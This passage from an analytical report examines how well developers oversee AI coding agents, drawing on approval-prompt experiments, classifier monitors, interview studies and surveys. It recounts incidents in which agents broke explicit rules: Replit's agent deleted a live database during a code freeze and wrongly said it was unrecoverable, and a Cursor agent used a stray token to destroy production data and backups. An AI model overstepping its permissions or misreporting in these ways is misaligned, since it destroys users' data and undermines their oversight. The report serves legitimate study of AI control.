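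Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). Some of this link is automatic, because a student who accepts everything must also accept the planted errors. But if students reliably noticed the errors, they would reject them however often they used Tab, and the link would disappear. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to fail fewer checks, though this correlation was weaker (−0.26).

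Failing the checks correlated only weakly with students' performance on the programming task (−0.17). A student could accept a wrong line, see a test fail and correct it later, so the finished program would not show the lapse. An agent's supervisor can also correct code before it is deployed, but has no such chance with a command that deletes data as soon as it runs.

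## Approval prompts: a controlled test and records of use

An approval prompt lets the supervisor stop a destructive command before it runs. A team that doubts that its agent will always obey "never delete production data" may rely on these prompts as a backstop. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well that backstop works, along with records of how people use approval prompts in Claude Code. It announced at the same time that a classifier would replace the user as the default reviewer, so it had a commercial reason to show that people review badly.

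### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

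The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

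The 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate is 11.6% to 15.8%, which accounts only for chance differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a different selection might have given a noticeably different rate. The same limitation applies to the six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The testers also did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116 commands, not 6. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's raises the total from 937 commands to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who reviews this casually adds little as a second check.

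These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The classifier doesn't seem to have got its score by refusing indiscriminately, because in an earlier Anthropic test it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

### Attention that fades, and attention that was never there

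Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls the testers' decline "approval fatigue", meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that it appeared within weeks in Claude Code.

The decline resembles habituation to security warnings, in which people respond less to a warning as it recurs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise research in which repeated exposure to warnings reduced people's attention to them, and studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues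 that found less habituation to warnings that changed their appearance. A coding agent's prompts look much the same every time, and they come quickly. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) counted nine stops for approval in one short test and 13 in another. At that rate, a developer would reach 50 prompts after four or five small tasks.

Habituation is one possible cause, but the testers may also have been tired by then, or they may have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that the next one would probably be harmless too. A prompt that changes its appearance might counter habituation, and a break might counter tiredness, but neither gives people a reason to expect a harmful prompt.

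Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who worked quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the decline could come from differences between testers. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, Wu and colleagues still listed a decline within sessions as a hypothesis for future studies.

Even taken at face value, the decline explains few of the misses. If every tester had blocked dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, a difference of only 36 out of the 910 they approved. The other misses need an explanation that already applied near the start of the session, such as a habit of approving prompts formed in earlier work.

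### Low stakes and rare danger

One such explanation is that the testers, like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, had little to lose. Deleting a database in a test environment harms nobody, so a tester who cared only about finishing could sensibly approve everything. A developer with a real database has more reason to read the prompt and knows better what the command would destroy. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, so the experiment could err in either direction.

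It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption. If many of them could not understand the command, the 13.6% understates what an experienced developer would catch.

Bad prompts were also rare, with only one in a session that could contain more than 50 prompts. People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action by hand. Another had a model review the actions. A third wrote standing rules in advance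 by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and the system applied those rules.

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those approving by hand and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Yan's counts imply that the group with rules had 35 people and blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions. People approving by hand therefore blocked about 60% and the automated reviewer about 54%. A gap that small could be chance, and it is far smaller than the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

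Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They reviewed only 18 actions, more than a third of which were overreach, and the prompts described each action so that people didn't have to decipher a shell command. Participants had also judged two examples of each kind of consequence beforehand, which may have made them more alert. The low rate in Anthropic's experiment may therefore be typical of the conditions that coding agents create, with many technical prompts and very few dangerous ones, and is probably not a fixed limit on human review.

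Yan's result is also relevant to whether having rules makes people check less. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreaching actions reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those actions. That is at least 58% of the overreaching actions they could have seen in a prompt, whereas people without rules approved about 40%. This gap could be partly because participants who strongly objected to deletions chose "never" and so had no deletion prompts to refuse. But that can't explain why the group with rules blocked less overall.

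It would fit the idea that people become less careful at approval prompts once they have set rules. But the designs also differed in other ways, including the number of prompts, and Yan compares only the complete designs. The rules were also enforced, so participants had better grounds for trusting them than a developer has for trusting a line in CLAUDE.md.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the roughly 93% Anthropic reported in earlier posts. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

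A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every action if nearly all of them were safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in Codex in which a separate agent reviews any action that needs to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is automated, yet it is higher than the approval rate among Claude Code's users. The two companies' figures cover different products and actions, but they show that a high approval rate alone isn't evidence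 of inattention.

The approval rate also barely changes with how many dangerous commands people catch. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and refuse 300 of the safe ones for reasons such as a clumsy approach. They approve 96.99% of all prompts if they catch one dangerous command and 96.90% if they catch all 10.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the response to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that the same product can get people to push back. But a plan is presented for discussion, and a developer may reject one just to change a detail. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, users can review and edit the plan before anything happens. Much more than 3% of plans may need a change, so the difference between the rejection rates doesn't show how carefully people read prompts or plans.

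In the records of use, users refuse about 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably for safe commands. In the experiment, testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands. If the testers' ordinary refusal rate was also near 3%, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones by then.

Whether skipping a prompt is complacent depends on how often prompts are dangerous. Suppose reading a prompt takes 15 seconds and catches half of violations, and each missed violation wastes 240 minutes. Reading then saves time on average if more than about 0.21% of prompts are violations. OpenAI's reviewing agent refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed. If a quarter of those would have done that much damage, the rate would be 0.24%, just above the threshold. Under these invented assumptions, a developer who skims routine prompts loses very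 little time on average, and the loss comes from also skimming the few commands that could do far more damage.

### Prompts that never appear

Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had handwritten at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

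Many of the handwritten rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users with such a broad rule could be about a quarter or nearly half. Under such a rule, "python scripts/cleanup.py" runs without a prompt, whatever the script deletes. If the developer is in manual mode and has no other enforced safeguard, only the line in CLAUDE.md protects the production database from the agent.

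Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to launch another copy of Codex with protections switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed decision. The two groups overlap slightly. Because people write reports when something goes wrong, the figures don't show how risky it is to switch prompts off, but they suggest that missing prompts matter at least as much as badly read ones.

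Switching off approval prompts is not always complacent. Anthropic provides a ready-made container, an isolated environment for the agent, so that Claude Code can run unattended. A developer who bypasses prompts there is relying on an enforced safeguard. Anthropic also found that its sandbox, which lets the agent run freely inside fixed limits, cut the number of prompts by 84%. The usage figures don't separate sessions where prompts were bypassed inside a container from those where they were bypassed on a laptop that holds production credentials.

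If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they catch roughly 10% overall. The allow rules would lower that further. Developers working on their own code might catch more than the testers did, but only when they see a prompt.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Developers can also supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it. In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

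Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is a fair objection to reading the rise in automatic approval as growing complacency. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Supervisors may be stepping in less often because the agent has improved, which would not be complacency.

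The evidence for active monitoring is weaker than it appears. The two trends are averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the same people who interrupt. A user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared, and these heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons that Anthropic lists is stopping a harmful action. An interruption may come too late to stop one, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command that drops a table takes much less. Anthropic later acknowledged in *How we contain Claude across products* that this style of supervision works only if users are technical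 and attentive enough to notice the agent going off track, and that it becomes harder as commands grow more complex and people run several agents.

### The classifier in the supervisor's place

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again, this time with reasoning before giving a verdict.

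The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of real unauthorised actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

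In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a request to clean up old accounts does not clearly authorise deleting customer data.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so in some cases a person was right and the classifier would have been wrong. In the experiment with paid testers, this happened in only 6 of 1,053 cases, but the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, and the classifier is known to be weak on actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

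Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, and Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a system that runs commands on the user's allowlist, tries to run others in a sandbox, and sends the rest to a classifier, which also receives the user's custom instructions. These examples do not settle whether software should replace the supervisor's attention or support it.

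### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real work comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

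This comparison is the only one of Anthropic's that measures harm in people's own projects, but users chose their own mode, and their choices probably depended on the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this kind of caution. If many users do the same, the sessions that could cause serious harm will be concentrated in manual mode, and manual approval will look less safe than it is.

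The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. At 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions, both modes would have 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. The rates could easily differ. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which may give the pipeline more chances to flag a session.

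If manual sessions really are more harmful, the reason may be broad permission rules rather than careless approval. A developer in manual mode who has allowed every Python command sees no prompt when the agent runs one. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, so the classifier reviews commands that this developer would never have seen. The 6.3% therefore reflects both how people have set up manual mode and how they respond to the remaining prompts.

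## What developers say they rely on

Records of approval prompts show how rarely people refuse an action, but not what they rely on when they allow it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee their agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users of agents. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the habits they described may partly be specific to that company.

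### Oversight before, during and after the work

The interviews covered four kinds of oversight. In a priori control, the developer sets limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by writing instructions or listing forbidden commands. In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, often splitting the job into small pieces. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in. Developers talked most about post hoc review, which means checking the finished result.

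The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small. On production software, an agent typically finished within a minute, so a developer could read the result instead of watching. But reading the result is too late to stop a command that deletes data.

Developers didn't report watching longer tasks more closely, so small tasks don't seem to be the only reason for light supervision. The longer runs they mentioned, of 15 to 25 minutes, came from prototype work and from the most advanced users, and developers said they supervised prototypes less. Some gave other reasons for not watching. One found that an agent rarely got back on track when redirected, so it was easier to stop it and start again. Another said the agent's explanations were wrong about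 10% of the time but always sounded confident.

### "The most important asset"

One developer called the repository's instruction file "the most important asset" and said it needed constant maintenance. Another said the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Several felt they had little control over what an agent did.

These views are compatible. The first developer described a context file that helps the agent understand the repository, and credited it with improving the agent's output. The file can do that even if the agent breaks some of its rules. When developers wanted to rule something out, some chose stronger measures. One kept a deny list of things the agent should never delete, and another worked in a sandbox because agents were so unpredictable. At least some heavy users therefore seem to know the difference between guidance and enforcement.

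Some developers took shortcuts even though they knew that agents ignore instructions. The one who complained about tangents preferred reading test results to reading the code because it was easier, but in another answer described going through the changed files one by one. Interviews like these show what people sometimes do, but not how often.

### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's work. The last column of the table applies each one to the rule "never delete production data".

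| Shortcut | What a developer described | How a deletion could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | Reading the plan and ignoring the steps in between | The plan says "remove test accounts", but the script connects to the production database |
| Treating passing tests as proof | Reading test results instead of code | The tests check the finished code, not the commands the agent ran while writing it |
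| Skimming | Looking over function names and the agent's summary | The production address is inside a function |
| Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar ground | Trusting its use of an unknown library | The developer doesn't know that the library's "reset" command drops tables |

Five developers relied on the plan in this way. One said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable", and had switched to writing detailed specifications and task lists for the model to "blindly follow". This is the closest anyone in the study came to saying that written text had replaced watching. But this developer had already found watching too slow and deliberately wrote the specifications to do less of it, whereas a developer lulled by a line in CLAUDE.md would watch less without deciding to.

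Another developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the source code as a black box. That would require complete tests, and the checks in *Looks Fine to Me* were incomplete.

The developer who skimmed also compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them. This can catch an agent whose explanation doesn't match what it did, but not one that mistakes the production database for a test copy and describes its changes as changes to the test copy.

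Even thorough review may not help much when developers work in an area they don't know well. The developer who valued the instruction file highly had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. This offers some protection, though agents built on similar models may make the same mistake.

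Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair where mistakes do little harm. One developer read and approved every line of "serious" software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. This can be dangerous because an agent working on a demo may have credentials for something more valuable.

### Experts who kept close control

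*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who supervised agents closely. The researchers watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. Three, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of these three refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

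The methods may explain part of the difference. People thinking aloud for researchers on a video call have a reason to be careful, whereas the interviews covered habits over a longer period. The survey recruited people who had shown an interest in AI tools on GitHub, and only 6% of those contacted responded. The two studies' findings are also more similar than the second one's title suggests. In both, developers read code closely when they knew the field and relied more on results when they didn't.

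Three of the observed developers and 18 of the survey respondents used written rules. At least two of those three were among the nine who reviewed every change, so written rules and close review can go together. Their rules were about readability and testing, however, so this doesn't show how people behave when a rule forbids something dangerous. One survey respondent wrote that an agent reads the latest documentation and is then "forced to comply", but didn't say whether this mistaken belief led to less checking.

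A smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), found much less engagement. Four engineers used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. They paid most attention during planning. Once the agent started work, two of them looked away from the screen, and a third said the words that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did.

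Nothing depended on this script, and a careful reviewer might never count the functions. The engineer who refused to read everything was the one who noticed inconsistencies in the output and had the agent correct them. The study covered only four people and one task, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for than for learning how engineers usually behave.

Most of this evidence is about code rather than the actions that a rule against deleting data would restrict. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some may have done this only for fairly harmless actions, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% would approve a deletion that way. But a team can't assume that its most careful code reviewers are also careful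 with commands.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and give their agents more freedom, so knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause the looser review. But that knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

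### Distrust and checking in large surveys

Software companies often cite Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) for its finding that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025. It sells SonarQube, a code-checking tool that a chapter of the report calls "the essential verification layer for AI code". Sonar also uses the survey to argue that SonarQube's users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code.

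The gap between the two figures is less alarming than it looks, because each counts everyone who did not "completely agree" with a statement in Sonar's survey. Only 4% completely agreed that they trusted AI code to be correct, so the 96% includes people who somewhat agreed. Only 48% completely agreed that they always check it, so the 52% also includes people who somewhat agreed. At least 48% of respondents must be in both groups, but a developer who mostly trusts the code and mostly checks it would be in both without contradiction. In the same survey, 95% said they spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

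A survey that asked a different question found a much higher rate of checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it too had an interest in showing that human review is under strain. Still, the answers suggest that "manually reviewed" can mean much less than reading and understanding every line.

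In Stack Overflow's latest developer survey (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about their trust in AI. The most common answer, chosen by 48.0%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 12.3% didn't trust AI for most work tasks, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow says that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier, but the answer options had changed. In 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it. Many of those people could have chosen "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their minds.

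That answer is also ambiguous. Some people may mean that they trust the output after verifying it. Others may mean that they trust it because they could verify it if they wanted to, and they might check very little.

### Did the rules make anyone check less?

No published study seems to have asked developers whether written rules made them check an agent's work less. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interview guide has one question about tailoring agents, with custom instructions as an example, and another about testing the agent's work, but none that connects the two.

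The survey most directly about rules, *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered 99 practitioners' use of rule files. Of these, 77.78% said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. Many prohibitions therefore probably begin with someone noticing a mistake, which suggests that person was paying attention at the time. Colleagues who join the project later will not have seen the mistake that led to the prohibition.

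People who add a rule may also have good reason to trust it. Cai and colleagues examined 160 rule changes in open-source projects and found that the files' compliance with the rule rose from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% afterwards. A developer who sees a problem become rarer might reasonably check for it less, though more than a quarter of cases still didn't comply.

Developers' accounts of how they check code may be unreliable. Huang, Reyna and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. In the same trial, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. Since they misjudged their own speed by that much, they could also have overestimated how thoroughly they read.

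Lapses in checking are especially hard to report because people usually learn of them only when something goes wrong. A developer who skimmed past a harmful command and never found out would remember the session as uneventful. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident in code whose defects they had missed. Developers have little reason to invent shortcuts, so their admissions are more believable than claims of diligence, but they can admit only to the shortcuts they know they take.

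Asking developers directly how rules affect their checking would have the same weakness. Developers could report that they deliberately stopped checking for deletions because CLAUDE.md forbids deletions, but not that their attention had drifted, and none of them could know how much they would have checked without the rule. A survey could more reliably show whether developers believe that anything besides the model enforces the rules in their context files. If nearly all of them know that nothing does, false beliefs about enforcement can't explain much complacency.

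## Incidents in which a written rule did not hold

Developers often don't realize they supervised an agent too loosely until it destroys something. A few have publicly described what they lost, what rules the agent had, and what they had assumed about its access. Their accounts are strong evidence that agents sometimes break explicit prohibitions, but much weaker evidence that the prohibitions made anyone less watchful.

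### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. Replit is a platform where people create and run software by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, and was not a programmer. Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, pieced together a timeline from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin checked the agent's work mostly by clicking through the app to look for bugs.

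On July 18, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit. The freeze therefore held only if the agent complied. A post on Replit's forum suggested using its context file, replit.md, as a workaround for ignored instructions. In *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions*, a user replied that the agent also kept breaking a styling rule written in that file.

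The agent could reach the live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

Lemkin doesn't seem to have trusted the freeze. Five days earlier, the agent had overwritten the app's database without asking, and on July 17 he worried about whether his freezes would hold. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post where he describes returning to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". In terms of the inspection model, he already believed that violations were likely, but he may have underestimated the loss L because he didn't know that a mistake in development would destroy live data.

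Accounts differ on what he was doing when the data disappeared. In Rebholz's timeline, he was working into the early hours. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he told the agent to freeze the code and later came back to find the data gone. An agent normally stops once it has answered a request, so even someone who distrusted the freeze could have thought it safe to step away. Leaving the agent alone would therefore not necessarily show that he relied on the rule.

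After the deletion, Lemkin believed the agent when it told him that he couldn't restore the database. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. If he had seen the guide, believing the agent was automation bias. It nearly caused a serious commission error, since he could have given up on data that still existed.

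Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Gizmodo, he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit's current documentation says that changes made in development no longer directly modify a published app's data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Even so, with separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy.

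### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane gives the most detailed first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company, PocketOS, makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to April 24, 2026.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credentials problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

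Crane says the rules the agent later quoted are consistent with Cursor's built-in instructions and his project's own rules. One told the agent, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess. Another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Read literally, the second rule didn't apply, because git manages versions of code and the agent deleted a storage volume through a web request. A colleague would probably understand that a ban on overwriting the project's history also rules out erasing the database, but a supervisor can't count on a model to extend a rule the same way.

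ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes an interview in which Crane showed the project's rules on screen. It says the rules also included a general ban on destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The agent broke that rule as written. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that written rules are not enough.

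Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete data. He says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. In both accounts, Crane had left a credential within the agent's reach without knowing what it could do.

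PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, while rental firms dealt with customers whose bookings had vanished. Railway later recovered all the data. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway extended this to deletions requested by software, such as the agent's. It also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane comes closer than Lemkin to saying that he relied on written rules. He cites the "explicit safety rules in our project configuration" as part of a set-up that followed vendors' advice, and writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". But he wrote this after the loss, in a post where he blamed Cursor and Railway and mentioned that he had contacted lawyers, so he had a reason to present the rules as protection he was entitled to trust. Calling the rules a safeguard also doesn't show that he checked the agent's work less because of them.

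Crane doesn't say in his post what he was doing when the agent acted, or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. An approval prompt might have helped, because the command contained "volumeDelete", which is easier to recognise as dangerous than "python scripts/cleanup.py". If Crane had switched prompts off because the rules seemed sufficient, the rules would have reduced his supervision. He could also have switched them off to avoid interruptions, or approved the command without reading it. ServiceNow says only that the agent worked much faster than he could review its work.

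### Confessions written on request

The press widely quoted apologies from both agents. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model whose prompt contains the rules, a record of its command and an accusation like this one can write a convincing confession whatever caused the command. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data, a claim he was able to test.

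Parts of such a text may still be true, and other records can confirm some of them. The PocketOS agent's main statements differ in whether they can be confirmed this way.

| The agent's statement | Other evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| A rule told it never to guess | The rules file |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The session log |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The session log |
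| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | At most, text the model produced before the command |

ServiceNow asked Crane whether the explanation came from the original session or a new one. In a new session, the model might not have had a record of what the agent did. The original session would have included that record, but the model's account of its motives would still be newly generated text.

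In a smaller incident, a developer who writes as takagoto put "Always create a PR and target staging" in a project's CLAUDE.md so that nobody would push changes to staging without a pull request, which lets others review them first. The developer later pushed directly to staging, and Claude let it happen. Asked why, Claude replied that the rule was in CLAUDE.md and "I just didn't follow it". The developer called the answer perfect, but it explains little. Claude could have said the same thing if the file hadn't loaded until the developer asked about it, and that problem would need a different remedy.

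This developer may have relied on the rule a little, since they imply in the post that Claude should have objected to the push. Nothing was lost, and the developer now trusts branch protection and other enforced safeguards for anything important.

### When watching is not enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue told OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a computer at her home, to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and a screenshot of the chat, in which the agent reported each command as it ran. One command was meant to trash every inbox message older than a certain date, except those on a list to keep. Yue noticed and asked what was going on, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

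Yue was paying attention, so this wasn't complacency in the ordinary sense. But the instruction could have affected where she was, because someone who expects an agent to ask before each action has less reason to stay near the machine. That would be a form of risk compensation. She doesn't say in her post whether she would have stayed closer without the instruction.

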